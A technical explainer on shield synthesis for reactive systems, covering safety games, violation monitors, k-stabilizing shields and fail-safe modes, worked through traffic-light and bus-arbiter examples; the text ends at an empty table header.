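# Shields that interfere as little as possible: k-stabilizing and admissible shields

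## What a shield does and the games used to build one

A shield is a small finite-state machine that sits between a system and the world it acts on. At every time step, it reads the system's input and output and emits its own output in the same step. It nearly always copies the system's output, substituting a different one only when the system's output would make it impossible to keep guaranteeing a fixed set of safety rules. An algorithm builds the shield from those rules alone, without examining the system's internals. The literature calls the system the *design*, a term from hardware engineering that can cover a circuit, a planning program, a human operator or a learned controller. A *deviation* is a time step in which the shield's output differs from the design's. All shields guarantee safety, and k-stabilizing and admissible shields also carry a guarantee about how soon deviations stop.

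*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed shields for critical properties that engineers could not prove on complex hardware. Model checking, which proves by exhaustive analysis that a design obeys a property, often fails on large designs because the analysis grows too big. Sometimes engineers cannot even attempt a proof because the design contains a third-party component whose source code they do not have. Reactive synthesis, which generates a correct system directly from its specification, needs a complete specification, and writing one can be as hard as building the system. Engineers may therefore believe a design is correct but be unable to confirm a few critical properties. A shield enforces only those properties, so the effort of building it depends on their size and not on the size of the design. A certifier can examine the shield, or the procedure that produced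 it, instead of the design.

*Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) extended the case for shields to systems that keep changing through machine learning, to hardware faults and to human error. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes shielding for agents that learn by trial and error. In its terms, a post-shield overwrites an action after the agent has picked it, and a pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to pick from. The original hardware shield is a post-shield.

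Researchers had built runtime enforcers before 2015, but for programs that could wait. One early method halted the program at a violation, another suppressed or inserted actions, and a third held actions in a buffer until the execution had proved safe. None of these works for a reactive system, which runs without end and must produce an output at every step. A traffic signal, for example, can't simply hold back a command until later events prove it harmless, because it must show some other command in the meantime, and the later events depend on inputs that have not arrived. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, formalize this requirement as instantaneity. The corrected sequence must contain exactly as many events as the original, so the enforcer can edit an event but cannot delay, insert or drop one. Their enforcer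 may edit inputs as well as outputs, whereas a shield may change only outputs.

### Machines, specifications and games

The theory treats the design as a Mealy machine, a standard model of a device that produces an output immediately for each input. It has a finite set Q of states, an initial state q₀, an input alphabet Σᵢ and an output alphabet Σₒ. In hardware, a letter of either alphabet is a row of bits, one for each wire. When the machine is in state q and reads the input x, its output function λ gives the output λ(q, x) and its transition function δ gives the next state δ(q, x). The *trace* of a run is its sequence of input-output pairs.

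The shield is a second Mealy machine with its own state s and functions δ′ and λ′. It reads the design's input and output as a pair and outputs a letter from the design's output alphabet. In a step with input x, the world therefore receives λ′(s, (x, λ(q, x))). This serial composition of a design D and a shield S is usually written D ∘ S. The shield sends no information back to the design.

The rules are safety properties, each of which forbids some bad event that nothing later in the trace can repair. Engineers write such a property as a *safety automaton*, a finite-state machine that reads one input-output pair per step and has a set F of safe states. A trace satisfies the property if the automaton never leaves F. Several properties combine into a single product automaton, the specification φ. φ need not describe the whole design. For example, a traffic signal controller may contain code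 for managing traffic flow at different hours and in different weather, none of which appears in φ.

Keeping the automaton in F requires planning ahead, because its next state depends partly on inputs that the design does not control. A *safety game* models the worst case with two players, the environment and the system, who play on the states of φ. In each state the environment picks an input, the system sees it and picks an output, and the automaton moves to the next state. The system wins if the play never leaves F. A strategy for the system assigns an output to every pair of state and input, and in safety games the system needs no memory beyond the current state. The strategy is winning from a state if it keeps the play in F for every possible sequence of inputs. The *winning region* W is the set of states from which the system has a winning strategy.

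An algorithm finds W by working backwards from the unsafe states. It first marks all of them, then marks each state in which the environment has an input for which every output leads to a marked state. It repeats the second step until it finds no new states to mark. The unmarked states form W. In their 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues describe the same computation for games in which the system moves before the environment, and note that it takes time linear in the size of the game graph. If the initial state is marked, no shield for φ exists, and the engineers have to weaken the specification.

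A three-state example from Bloem and colleagues, repeated in the 2017 paper, shows why the shield must watch W and not F. The specification has one input bit i, one output bit o, and states r₀, r₁ and rₓ, of which only rₓ is unsafe. The automaton starts in r₀ and stays there as long as o equals i. If o differs from i, it moves to r₁. From r₁, whether the next state is rₓ depends only on i. The algorithm marks rₓ and then r₁, because one value of i leads from r₁ to rₓ. It never marks r₀, because setting o equal to i keeps the automaton there for either input. So F contains r₀ and r₁, while W contains only r₀.

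Nothing bad has happened in r₁, and with favourable inputs nothing bad ever will. But a shield that waited until r₁ to act would be too late to guarantee safety, because it can change o but not i. It has to intervene on the step that leaves r₀. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the physical example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but at high speed cannot avoid a crash, even though it has not hit anything yet.

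The winning region also defines what counts as an error. A finite trace is wrong if its run has visited a state outside W, and correct otherwise. A *wrong output* is one that turns a correct trace into a wrong one. In the example, an output o that differs from i in r₀ is wrong even though the specification still holds at that moment. This definition considers the worst case over future inputs, however unlikely. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) concede that this can be overly conservative. But it makes the guarantee hold for every input sequence that the model of the world allows, provided the model is accurate.

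### The two conditions that define a shield

The 2017 definition by Könighofer and colleagues requires a shield to be correct and to avoid unnecessary deviation. Correctness means that D ∘ S satisfies φ for every design D. Avoiding unnecessary deviation means that, for every design and every trace of it that is not wrong, the shield's output equals the design's output at each step. Covering every design is a strong requirement, but it is useful because nobody has to analyse the design at hand. The 2015 paper allowed one relaxation, in which the synthesis algorithm may rely on properties that engineers have already proved, and this can yield a smaller shield.

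A winning strategy for the safety game is already a circuit that satisfies φ, so an engineer could ensure correctness by replacing the design's outputs with that circuit's. Bloem and colleagues reject this because the design may have good properties that nobody wrote into φ. Their example is a crossing of a highway and a farm road, with two rules: both roads must never have green at once, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A circuit hard-wired to red on both roads always obeys these rules. Its behavior and their shield's are compared below, with each pair giving the highway's light and then the farm road's.

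| Emergency vehicle | Design's output | Shield's output | Hard-wired circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | red, red | red, red | red, red |
| no | red, green | red, green | red, red |
| no | green, red | green, red | red, red |
| no | green, green (wrong) | green, red | red, red |
| yes | red, red | red, red | red, red |
| yes | anything else (wrong) | red, red | red, red |

The hard-wired circuit is correct with any controller. But it violates the ban on unnecessary deviation in the second and third rows, where it overrides harmless outputs, so no car ever crosses. The shield changes the controller's output only in the rows where that output is wrong. If p stands for the emergency signal, and h and f for green on the highway and the farm road, the shield's outputs are h′ = ¬p ∧ h and f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f. The authors' tool built a shield for these two rules with three logic gates and no memory.

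The rule against unnecessary deviation matters only where φ allows the design more than one output. In the three-state example, the only correct output in r₀ is a copy of i, so a replacement circuit that always copies i to o would itself be a shield.

The 2015 paper expressed the same requirement in terms of distances. One function measures how far the shield's outputs differ from the design's, and another measures how badly the design has violated φ. In an optimal shield, the first distance may never exceed the second. Since the distance between two output sequences never decreases as they get longer, an optimal shield cannot deviate while a violation is still avoidable.

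Building a machine that meets both conditions requires little more than the winning region. Cano and colleagues give the current form of the method, which starts by computing the most permissive winning strategy. This strategy allows every output from which the system can still guarantee safety. The shield passes on the design's output if the strategy allows it, and otherwise replaces it with an allowed one. The method has no rule for choosing among the allowed outputs.

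### What the two conditions leave open

Correctness and the bar on unnecessary deviation prevent a shield from deviating before the first wrong output, but they do not determine when deviations must end. Once a trace contains a wrong output, the bar no longer applies to it, and correctness requires only safety. For example, a machine could copy the design's outputs until the first wrong one, then ignore the design permanently and play a winning strategy instead. This machine satisfies φ with every design and leaves every correct trace unchanged, so it is a shield by definition. Attached to the crossing, it could respond to a single glitch by keeping the lights red forever.

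One repair is to judge each output against what the world has already received. Pinisetty and colleagues require this of their enforcers and call it transparency. An enforcer must let a new event through unchanged if the events it has already released, followed by the new one, satisfy the property. The recipe of Cano and colleagues has the same effect when a shield applies it at every step, and either rule excludes the machine that disconnects the design. Neither rule limits how long a deviation can last, because after a correction the design may send a long run of outputs that are each unacceptable in the world's current state.

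A design receives no signal when the shield corrects its output, so it updates its own state as if its original output had gone out, while the environment responds to the shield's output. After that, the state the design assumes can differ from the actual state. Bloem and colleagues observed this with a bus arbiter, the circuit that decides which component may use a shared data line. The rule was that after a burst of four transfers begins, no other access may start until the burst is over. They planted a bug that made the arbiter count one transfer too many when a burst began before the line was ready. In step 7 of their trace, the arbiter signalled a new burst while one transfer of the old burst remained, and the shield blocked the signal. For the next three steps the arbiter counted down a burst that did not exist, while the line stood idle. The two states matched again in step 11.

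That mismatch caused some idle time but only one deviation, because the arbiter output "no new start" while it counted through a burst that wasn't happening, and the specification happens to allow that output on an idle line. If the specification had required a different output on an idle line, the shield would have had to keep overriding the arbiter until the count ran out.

A shield sees only the design's inputs and outputs, so it cannot read the design's state. The 2017 paper models an error as a fault, such as a transmission error, that replaces a correct output with a wrong one. Often several correct outputs were possible at that point, each leading to a different next state of the design. If the shield's correction fits a different state from the one the design is in, the shield may have to keep deviating from the design's outputs. The safety game gives no basis for choosing among the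 corrections, because it treats every output that keeps the play in W as equally good.

The problem is milder when the design can observe the result of the correction. In the reinforcement-learning setup, the agent observes its environment after each executed action, so it can plan its next action from the actual state, as far as the observation reveals it. A hardware design that reads only its own inputs does not get this feedback.

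Könighofer and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a shield should ideally end its deviations as soon as possible, and that this goal leaves room for interpretation. A k-stabilizing shield guarantees that, whatever the design does, deviations end within k steps of the design's latest wrong output, counting the step of that output. Admissible shields are for specifications where no such k exists.

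## A traffic light controller: handing control back within k steps

In their 2017 paper, Könighofer and colleagues use the traffic lights at a crossing to show why the choice of correction matters. In each time step the controller outputs rr, gr, rg or gg, where the first letter is the first road's colour and the second letter is the second road's. The shield must ensure that the roads never both have green, and that green never passes from one road to the other without at least one step of rr in between.

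The safety automaton for these rules only has to remember the last output, so its three safe states can be called GR, RR and RG. From RR, the outputs rr, gr and rg are legal. From GR, only gr and rr are legal, and from RG, only rg and rr. Any other output leads to a fourth state, which is unsafe. Because rr is legal in all three safe states, the system can stay safe forever from any of them. The winning region W therefore contains all three, and an output at this crossing is wrong only if it breaks a rule immediately.

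The paper compares two shields on the same short run, in which the controller sends gg in step 2.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | rr | gg | gr | gr | rr | |
| Shield A | rr | rg | rr | gr | rr | 2 |
| Shield B | rr | rr | gr | gr | rr | 1 |

Shield A replaces gg with rg, which is legal after rr. The controller then sends gr, but A can't pass that on because green would move directly from the second road to the first. A sends rr instead and copies the controller again in step 4. Shield B replaces gg with rr and can copy the controller again in step 3. Both are shields by the definition in the previous section, since both keep the lights safe and neither changes an output before the first error.

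Shield A deviated a second time because it had chosen rg in step 2, not because the controller made a second error. The controller could correctly have sent rr, gr or rg in that step, and its next output, gr, is legal after rr or gr but not after rg. Correcting gg to gr would have worked in this run, but it would have failed if the controller had sent rg in step 3. Only the correction rr leaves every possible correct next output legal. Shield B therefore copies every output that is legal after its own last output and replaces any other with rr.

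### Counting the k steps

The 2017 definition models errors as substitutions. Let x₀, x₁, … be the inputs and y₀, y₁, … the intended outputs, meaning the ones the design would have sent without faults. Together they form a correct trace. Faults replace some of the intended outputs, so that the design actually sends f₀, f₁, … . Wherever fᵢ differs from yᵢ, the output fᵢ must be wrong, given the intended trace up to step i − 1. E is the set of all steps i at which this happens, and s₀, s₁, … are the shield's outputs. The shield *k-stabilizes* the trace if its outputs satisfy the specification φ and if the following condition, as printed, holds:

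for every step j with sⱼ ≠ fⱼ, there is an error step i in E with j − i ≤ k.

A shield is k-stabilizing if it does this, with the same k, for every correct trace and every placement of errors. In effect, the shield has to guess which correct output each fault replaced, and the bound on its deviations must hold even when the guess is bad. The paper calls such a shield *adversely* k-stabilizing because the bound covers the worst-case intended trace.

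The printed formula does not match its explanation in the text. The text allows the shield to deviate for at most k consecutive steps "including the current step", so an error in step i permits deviations from step i to step i + k − 1. The formula also permits a deviation in step i + k, which makes k + 1 steps. It also sets no lower limit on j − i, so one late error would permit every deviation between the first error and itself. For example, if errors occur in steps 10 and 1,000, a deviation in step 500 satisfies the formula because 500 − 1,000 is less than any k.

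The original 2015 definition of Bloem and colleagues counts the step of the error within k. Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, count differently. They divide a run into an innocent phase without errors, a misstep phase consisting of the one wrong output, a deviation phase and a final phase in which the shield copies the design again. Their k limits only the deviation phase, so k + 1 outputs may differ in total. The same shield therefore gets a different number depending on the convention:

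| Convention | Permitted deviations for an error in step i | Smallest k for shield B, single error |
|---|---|---|
| Bloem and colleagues, 2015 | i to i + k − 1 | 1 |
| Humphrey and colleagues, 2016 | i to i + k | 0 |
| Könighofer and colleagues, 2017, prose | i to i + k − 1 | 1 |
| Könighofer and colleagues, 2017, formula | any step up to i + k | 0 |

Here, the 2015 definition and the 2017 prose are taken to mean that a shield may deviate in step j only if there is an error step i with 0 ≤ j − i ≤ k − 1. The condition does not appear in this form in any of the three papers. Under this reading, shield B is 1-stabilizing, and shield A needs k = 2.

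### The violation monitor

A person can see that rr is the best correction at this crossing, but a synthesis algorithm needs a method that works for any safety automaton. To determine whether it can stop deviating, a shield must compare the actual state of φ with the state implied by the design's behavior. The shield can compute the actual state simply by running φ on its own outputs. To track the implied state, Bloem and colleagues build an automaton U, the *violation monitor*, which reads the inputs and the design's outputs.

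The construction starts by solving the safety game on φ for its winning region W. Until the first error, U follows a single state of φ. After a wrong output, nothing in the trace reveals which correct output the fault replaced, so U goes on from every state that a correct output could have produced. This is a *subset construction*, a standard technique in automata theory in which each state of the new machine is a set of states of the old one. Let u be the set of states that U is tracking, x the current input and o the design's output. If o keeps φ inside W from at least one state in u, the next set is

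u′ = {δ(q, (x, o)) ∈ W : q ∈ u},

where δ is the transition function of φ. Tracked states from which o would have been wrong drop out. If o is wrong from every state in u, U counts an error, and the next set is

u′ = {δ(q, (x, o′)) ∈ W : q ∈ u, o′ any output}.

The second formula replaces the design's output with every possible output but keeps the actual input x, because only outputs are in doubt.

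Suppose the lights are in GR and the controller sends gg. That is wrong from GR, the only tracked state. The correct outputs would have been gr and rr, so U moves to the set {GR, RR}. If the controller sends gg again, the output is wrong from both tracked states and U counts a second error. From GR a correct output leads to GR or RR, and from RR it leads to any of the three safe states, so U now tracks all three. If the controller then sends rr, which is legal from each of them, every path leads to RR and the uncertainty is gone. (The same sequence appears as an example in the 2017 paper, whose text names the state for a green first road at the end. The edges of the automaton lead to RR.)

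Repeating this for every set gives the complete monitor:

| Tracked states | rr | gr | rg | gg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR | RR | GR | error: GR, RR | error: GR, RR |
| RR | RR | GR | RG | error: all three |
| RG | RR | error: RG, RR | RG | error: RG, RR |
| GR, RR | RR | GR | RG | error: all three |
| RG, RR | RR | GR | RG | error: all three |
| all three | RR | GR | RG | error: all three |

Every row whose set includes RR has the same entries. After any error the set includes RR, so in the next step U accepts every output except gg. Shield B corrects the output to rr, which also puts the world in RR, where the same three outputs are legal. So B has to deviate only in steps where U counts an error.

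At the crossing, one accepted output always identifies the design's state, since each state is named after the last output. Some other specifications require more. Humphrey and colleagues give a three-state automaton over two output bits in which an error in state F leaves two candidates, F and S. If the design next sets both bits, the output is legal from both candidates, so the monitor U must still track two states, now S and T.

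### Errors that the monitor misses

U counts a second error only if the design's output fits none of the tracked states. If a single error can explain all the outputs so far, U counts only one. Bloem and colleagues call this an "innocent until proved guilty" philosophy and consider it essential for minimizing interference. U can therefore miss a real fault. In the following run, which starts in GR, the controller would keep the first road green throughout without faults, but faults corrupt its outputs in steps 1 and 2.

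| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended output | gr | gr | gr | gr |
| Output sent | gg | rg | gr | gr |
| States tracked before the step | GR | GR, RR | RG | RG, RR |
| Does U count an error? | yes | no | yes | no |
| Shield B's output | rr | rg | rr | gr |

In step 2 the output rg is a real error, since the controller is holding the first road at green. But rg would have been correct if the intended output in step 1 had been rr, and U is still tracking RR for that case. So U accepts rg and tracks the design as being in RG. When the controller correctly sends gr in step 3, U treats that as an error, one step after the real one, and the shield sends rr. The lights stay safe in every step because the shield checks its own outputs against φ independently of U, but the second road does get an unintended green.

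Whether the shield meets the bound depends on how k is counted. The deviation in step 3 falls in a step where U counts an error, so the shield satisfies k = 1 as the monitor measures it. Measured from the actual fault in step 2, however, the deviation comes one step too late. No shield could avoid this, because a controller that intended rr and then rg, with a single fault in step 1, would have sent the same two outputs, and a bound of one step would then require the shield to copy rg. If k had to be counted from actual faults, as the 2017 definition literally requires, the crossing would need k = 2 once faults could occur in consecutive steps.

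U can miss a fault only if the faulty output is legal from some state it is tracking. It catches every gg, because gg is never legal. At the crossing, the first miss must come in the step right after a counted error, because that is the only time U tracks more than one state. After a miss, U follows a state that the design is not in, so it can miss more faults. If another fault had turned the output of step 3 into rg, U would have accepted that too. A specification that keeps U tracking several states for longer gives it more steps in which it can miss a fault. Bloem and colleagues also mention a variant that does not assume the intended output was legal and tracks every state of the specification after an error.

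### A safety game with a counter

The monitor detects errors, but it does not yet limit how long the shield may deviate after one. For that, the 2015 construction adds a counter c to U, with values from 0 to k. The counter starts at 0 and jumps to k whenever U counts an error. In every later step without an error it drops by 1 until it reaches 0. The shield may deviate in a step if c is above 0 once that step has updated it. With k = 1, an error sets c to 1, which permits a deviation in that same step, and the next correct output brings c back to 0. With k = 2 the shield gets one further step. This is why the 2015 count includes the step of the error. (A second error while c is above 1 sends the original 2015 shield into a permanent fail-safe mode, where it still enforces φ but no longer limits its deviations.)

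The *deviation monitor* T has two states, t₀ and t₁. In each step, it moves to t₀ if the design's and the shield's outputs are equal and to t₁ if they differ. T is needed only so that the winning condition can refer to deviations, because a safety game can forbid states but cannot directly forbid pairs of outputs.

The algorithm then forms a product game. A position consists of the tracked set u, the counter c, the state t of the deviation monitor and a state q of the specification. In each round the environment picks both the input and the design's output, and the shield answers with its own output. Making the design part of the opponent is what gives the shield a guarantee that holds for every design. U reads the design's output, φ reads the shield's output and T reads both. A position is safe if it meets two conditions:

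- q is a safe state of φ;
- if c = 0, then t = t₀.

The first condition is correctness. The second prevents the shield from deviating outside a recovery phase. Since c is 0 until the first error, the second condition also rules out unnecessary deviation. A winning strategy for this game is a k-stabilizing shield, and the standard algorithm for safety games can find one.

The game for this crossing is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose k = 1, the state is GR and the controller sends gg. U moves to {GR, RR} and c becomes 1, so the shield may deviate, and it can legally send either gr or rr. If it sends gr, the controller can send rg next, which fits the tracked state RR, so U counts no error and c falls to 0. The shield then has no safe output, because rg directly after gr is unsafe and so is any deviation with c = 0. The algorithm would therefore mark the position after gr as losing.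 If the shield sends rr instead, it can copy whatever correct output comes next. Solving the game thus gives shield B's policy without any special knowledge of traffic lights.

With k = 2, shield A also wins the game. After A corrects gg to rg and the controller sends gr, the counter c is still 1, so A may deviate once more to pass through rr. By the time c reaches 0, A can copy the controller again. A safety game does not rank winning strategies, so an algorithm that started with k = 2 could return either shield. Bloem and colleagues therefore start with k = 1 and raise it by one each time the shield has no winning strategy, which ensures that the first k that works is the smallest possible. For some specifications no finite k works and the search would never end, so their tool stops at a limit set by the user.

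If the synthesis relies on properties that engineers have already proved, the construction also includes a *validity monitor*, which records whether the design has ever left the winning region of those properties. This never happens if the proof is right, so the game treats every position after such an event as safe, and the shield doesn't have to handle those positions. None of the 2015 experiments uses this option.

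### What the construction costs

The tracked sets contribute most to the shield's size and the time needed to build it. A specification with n states has 2ⁿ sets of states, so the monitor has at most (k + 1) · 2ⁿ + 1 states, including the fail-safe state. The deviation monitor doubles this bound, and the copy of φ multiplies it by n. Without proved properties, the running time for a given k is O(k² · 2²ⁿ · n²). The crossing has three safe states and one unsafe state, so the monitor's bound is 33 states when k = 1, but only six can occur, one for each row of the monitor's table.

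The number of sets that can occur matters more in practice than the number of states in the specification. Bloem and colleagues ran their tool on ten commonly used specification patterns, and put a deadline on events that had to happen eventually so that each pattern became a safety property. A pattern in which one signal must follow another had 259 states with a deadline of 256 steps, and the tool built its shield in 34 seconds. Another pattern requires a signal p to occur before a signal r once a signal q has occurred. With a deadline of 12 steps, the tool built a shield for this pattern in 5.4 seconds. With a deadline of 16 steps, the pattern still had only 18 states, but the tool took 377 seconds and produced a shield with 13,140 logic gates, compared with 890 for the 259-state specification. Könighofer and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of states the monitor must track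 after an error, which stays small for some properties and becomes large for others.

### Measuring deviation against violation

The counter is one way to make "as little interference as possible" precise. Bloem and colleagues derived it from the more general framework of two distances that the previous section introduced. The *output distance* d compares the design's output sequence with the shield's. It is 0 for equal sequences. When both sequences grow by the same output it stays the same, and when they grow by different outputs it must increase. A *violation severity* v assigns a number to each trace of the design and must be 0 for every trace that satisfies φ. A shield is *optimal* if, for all inputs and all design outputs,

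v(shielded trace) = 0 and d(design's outputs, shield's outputs) ≤ v(design's trace).

The first part expresses correctness, and the second allows only small deviations for small violations. The simplest output distance is the number of steps in which the sequences differ. Severity can then be the smallest number of outputs that would have to change, in hindsight, to make the trace legal. In the five-step run at the start of this section, changing gg to rr is enough, so the severity is 1. Shield B deviates once, which is within the limit, but Shield A deviates twice, so it is not optimal.

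The second part also implies the result from the previous section that an optimal shield cannot deviate while a violation is still avoidable. The severity is 0 on any continuation that satisfies φ, so even one such deviation would exceed it.

"Unavoidable" is stricter in this proof than in the definition of a wrong output. In the proof, a violation is unavoidable only if no continuation satisfies φ. The definition uses the winning region W, so an output is wrong as soon as the system can no longer guarantee φ against the worst inputs. In the three-state example of the previous section, an output o that differs from the input i leads to r₁, where favourable inputs would still keep the trace safe. An optimal shield would have to copy o if favourable inputs follow, but if unfavourable inputs follow, copying o ends in a violation that no shield can repair. A shield has to decide before those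 inputs arrive, so no machine can be optimal for that specification if every violation has a severity above 0. The crossing doesn't have this problem, because all its safe states lie in W and every wrong output breaks a rule at once.

For k-stabilizing shields, the paper sets both measures to either 0 or infinity. Severity is 0 until the shield enters the fail-safe mode and infinite from then on. Output distance is infinite if the shield deviates outside a recovery phase and 0 otherwise. Strictly speaking, this breaks the framework's requirement that every difference increase the distance, since deviations inside a recovery phase add nothing. But it also removes the difficulty with the three-state example. A recovery phase begins as soon as the design leaves W, so the shield may act on the step into r₁ even though favourable inputs might have made the correction unnecessary. Thus k-stabilization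 takes from the framework the idea of weighing deviation against violation, and uses the winning region to decide when a violation has begun.

### Two planted bugs

Bloem and colleagues ran their test on the highway and farm road of the previous section, with the highway as the first road. They combined the two rules above with the rule that both roads must have red while an emergency vehicle is approaching. The emergency signal p is an input, so φ now depends on both inputs and outputs. When p = 1, rr is the only correct output, so even after an error the next tracked state must be RR. An error under p = 1 can even remove earlier uncertainty about the state.

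The design was a textbook traffic controller that also appears in the manual of the model checker VIS. A sensor on the farm road detects waiting cars, and a timer sets the length of each phase. Two bugs that an engineer could easily overlook were planted in the design. The first makes the controller switch green directly from the farm road to the highway if the last car leaves the farm road at one particular moment. The second is in the emergency routine, which turns only the highway's light red. This bug rarely shows because the farm road's light is red most of the time. The table shows the part of the run in which both bugs appear.

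| Time step | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency signal p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Controller's output | rg | rg | gr | gr | gr | rr | rr | rg | rr |
| States tracked before the step | RR | RG | RG | RG, RR | GR | GR | RR | RR | RR |
| Shield's output | rg | rg | rr | gr | gr | rr | rr | rr | rr |

In step 7 the controller switched directly from rg to gr. The shield could legally correct this to rg or rr. Choosing rg would have kept the farm road green for another step and forced a second deviation in step 8, when the controller sent gr again. The tool had built a 1-stabilizing shield, which must choose rr, and the shield was copying the controller again by step 8.

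The monitor's explanation of this episode was false. When gr arrived in step 8, U dropped RG and kept RR, as though the controller had computed rr in step 7. In fact the bug had made it compute gr both times. The mistake did no harm, because a controller that has just sent gr is in GR under either explanation. The definition describes errors as faults that corrupt a correct output as it is sent, whereas a programming bug makes the controller compute the wrong output. But the shield's outputs depend only on what the design sends, so the shield treats a bug the same way as a transmission error that produces the same outputs. The bound then applies to the errors that U counts.

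The second bug caused an error in step 12. An emergency vehicle had also approached in step 1, but the farm road's light was already red, so the faulty routine happened to produce the right output. In step 12 the controller was about to give the farm road green, and the routine failed to stop it. The shield output rr, the only legal correction, and did not deviate again. Over the whole run, it deviated in two steps, one for each error.

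The test uses two hand-picked bugs and one run of about fifteen steps, so it gives little evidence of how often such a shield would have to act at a real crossing. The evidence that the shield never needs more than one step comes from the game, which covers every controller. The tool can also pass a finished shield to VIS, which checks it independently of the program that built it.

Generating the shield took a fraction of a second. The raw circuit had 6 latches, which store one bit each, and 95 multiplexers, which select between two signals. ABC, a standard circuit optimizer, reduced this to 5 latches and 41 two-input gates. The shield for the two rules without memory needed three gates and no latches, so the rule about passing through rr accounts for nearly all of the hardware. The reduced circuit is still larger than necessary. Five latches can store 32 states, but Bloem and colleagues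 found that most of these were either unreachable or equivalent to others. Three distinct states remain, one for each safe state of the specification, and two latches could store them.

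## A bus arbiter: errors that strike during recovery

Shield B at the crossing needs only k = 1, so it stops deviating by the end of the step in which an error occurs. A shield with a larger k may still be deviating when the design makes its next error. Researchers have studied this case mainly on the AMBA bus arbiter.

AMBA is a standard from the chip designer ARM for connecting the components of a chip through shared lines, called a bus. Components called masters request the bus, the arbiter grants it to one master at a time, and the client signals when it is ready to accept data. A master can lock the bus until the client has accepted four pieces of data. The standard's term for this operation is a burst, but below it is called a *locked transfer* to distinguish it from a *burst error*, which means several wrong outputs in quick succession, some of them during recovery.

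### One blocked start, one lost transfer

The bus example in the first section used a single rule, which says that once a locked transfer has started, the arbiter may not start another access until it is over. The input B is 1 if the access is locked and has four beats, the input R is 1 if the client is ready, and the output s is 1 if the arbiter starts an access. The safety automaton is idle in state S0. In states S1 to S4, the number is how many beats remain, and each step with R = 1 lowers it by one. The starting step counts too, so starting a locked transfer leads to S3 if the client is ready and to S4 if it is not. Outside S0, the arbiter must send s = 0. Since s = 0 is legal in every state, all five safe states belong to the winning region W.

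The bug that Bloem and colleagues planted makes the arbiter move to S3 at every start, whether or not the client is ready. B is 1 throughout their trace.

| Time step | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client ready (R) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| State of the specification | S0 | S4 | S3 | S2 | S1 | S0 | S0 | S0 | S0 |
| State of the arbiter | S0 | S3 | S2 | S1 | S0 | S3 | S2 | S1 | S0 |
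| Arbiter's output s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shield's output s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arbiter's count runs one beat ahead of the real transfer, so the arbiter starts the next transfer one step too early, in step 7. The only legal correction is s = 0, and the last beat of the real transfer goes through in that step. The arbiter then counts through the blocked transfer and matches the bus again only in step 11.

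The shield changed one bit in one step, and no shield could have changed less. But the transfer the arbiter tried to start never took place, even though the specification would have allowed it to start in step 8. If the client were slow to get ready at the start of every real transfer, the bug would prevent every second transfer, and the shield would still be 1-stabilizing because k counts only changed outputs, not the service lost because of them.

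The violation monitor U doesn't detect the loss either. Given the inputs at step 7, a correct output could only have led to S0, so U tracks the arbiter as idle. The arbiter is actually in S3, but the output s = 0 is legal in both states, so it doesn't reveal the mismatch.

The shield for this rule has 4 latches and 77 gates after optimization. The admissible shield that Könighofer and colleagues later built for the same rule has 7 latches and 271 gates. It recovers no faster, because one step is already the minimum.

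### The fail-safe mode

This rule leaves the shield no choice in how to correct an error. When Bloem and colleagues combined several of the arbiter's rules, the smallest possible k rose to 2 for some combinations, so a second error could arrive during a recovery phase. They therefore assumed that violations are rare. If a second error still arrives too early, the shield enters the fail-safe mode. The assumption makes it more likely that a k-stabilizing shield exists, because the shield does not have to limit its deviations after such an error.

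The mode adds one state, u_E, to the violation monitor. If the output is wrong from every tracked state while the counter c is above 1, the monitor moves to u_E and never leaves. An error that occurs when c is 0 or 1 starts a recovery phase as usual.

An error in step i sets c to k, so a further error puts the shield in the fail-safe mode only if it occurs in steps i + 1 to i + k − 1. A 1-stabilizing shield has no such steps, so it can never enter the fail-safe mode. A 2-stabilizing shield enters it only if errors occur in two consecutive steps. With k = 5, there are four such steps after each error.

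In u_E, the winning condition of the game still requires the specification to stay in a safe state, so the shield's outputs satisfy φ in every later step, whatever the design does. (If the synthesis relied on properties that engineers had proved, this holds only as long as the design satisfies them.) However, the shield no longer has to copy the design, because that requirement applies only outside a recovery phase, when c = 0, and u_E has no counter. Any legal output is therefore acceptable from then on, even if the design never makes another error. The shield may turn into the hard-wired circuit that the ban on unnecessary deviation was meant to exclude. For an arbiter that must not grant the bus to two masters at once, it could decline all requests forever.

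Whether violations are rare depends on what causes them. In *Safety Guards*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2017) give radiation and failing memory as physical causes of burst errors. They also want shields to protect cars against attacks on their control units, and an attacker has no reason to space errors apart. An attacker who could force two wrong outputs in a row could permanently prevent a 2-stabilizing shield from recovering, though the shield would still enforce safety.

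### What k promises when errors repeat

Bloem and colleagues noted a simple remedy: remove u_E and reset c to k at every error. A shield that wins this modified game recovers from each error in the same way, however early the next one arrives. It may deviate in step j only if the monitor counted an error in one of the steps from j − k + 1 to j. Each error therefore permits at most k deviations, and m errors permit at most m · k. As in the previous section, this bound applies to the errors that the monitor counts.

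If errors are at least k steps apart, the formula also gives the minimum share of outputs that the shield copies unchanged. With k = 2 and an error every ten steps, the shield must copy at least eight outputs out of ten. But if errors keep coming, a shield can deviate for any number of steps in a row. Shield A from the crossing, which needs k = 2, does this when the controller sends gg in every second step. The lights start at rr, and the shield makes the same corrections as before.

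| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
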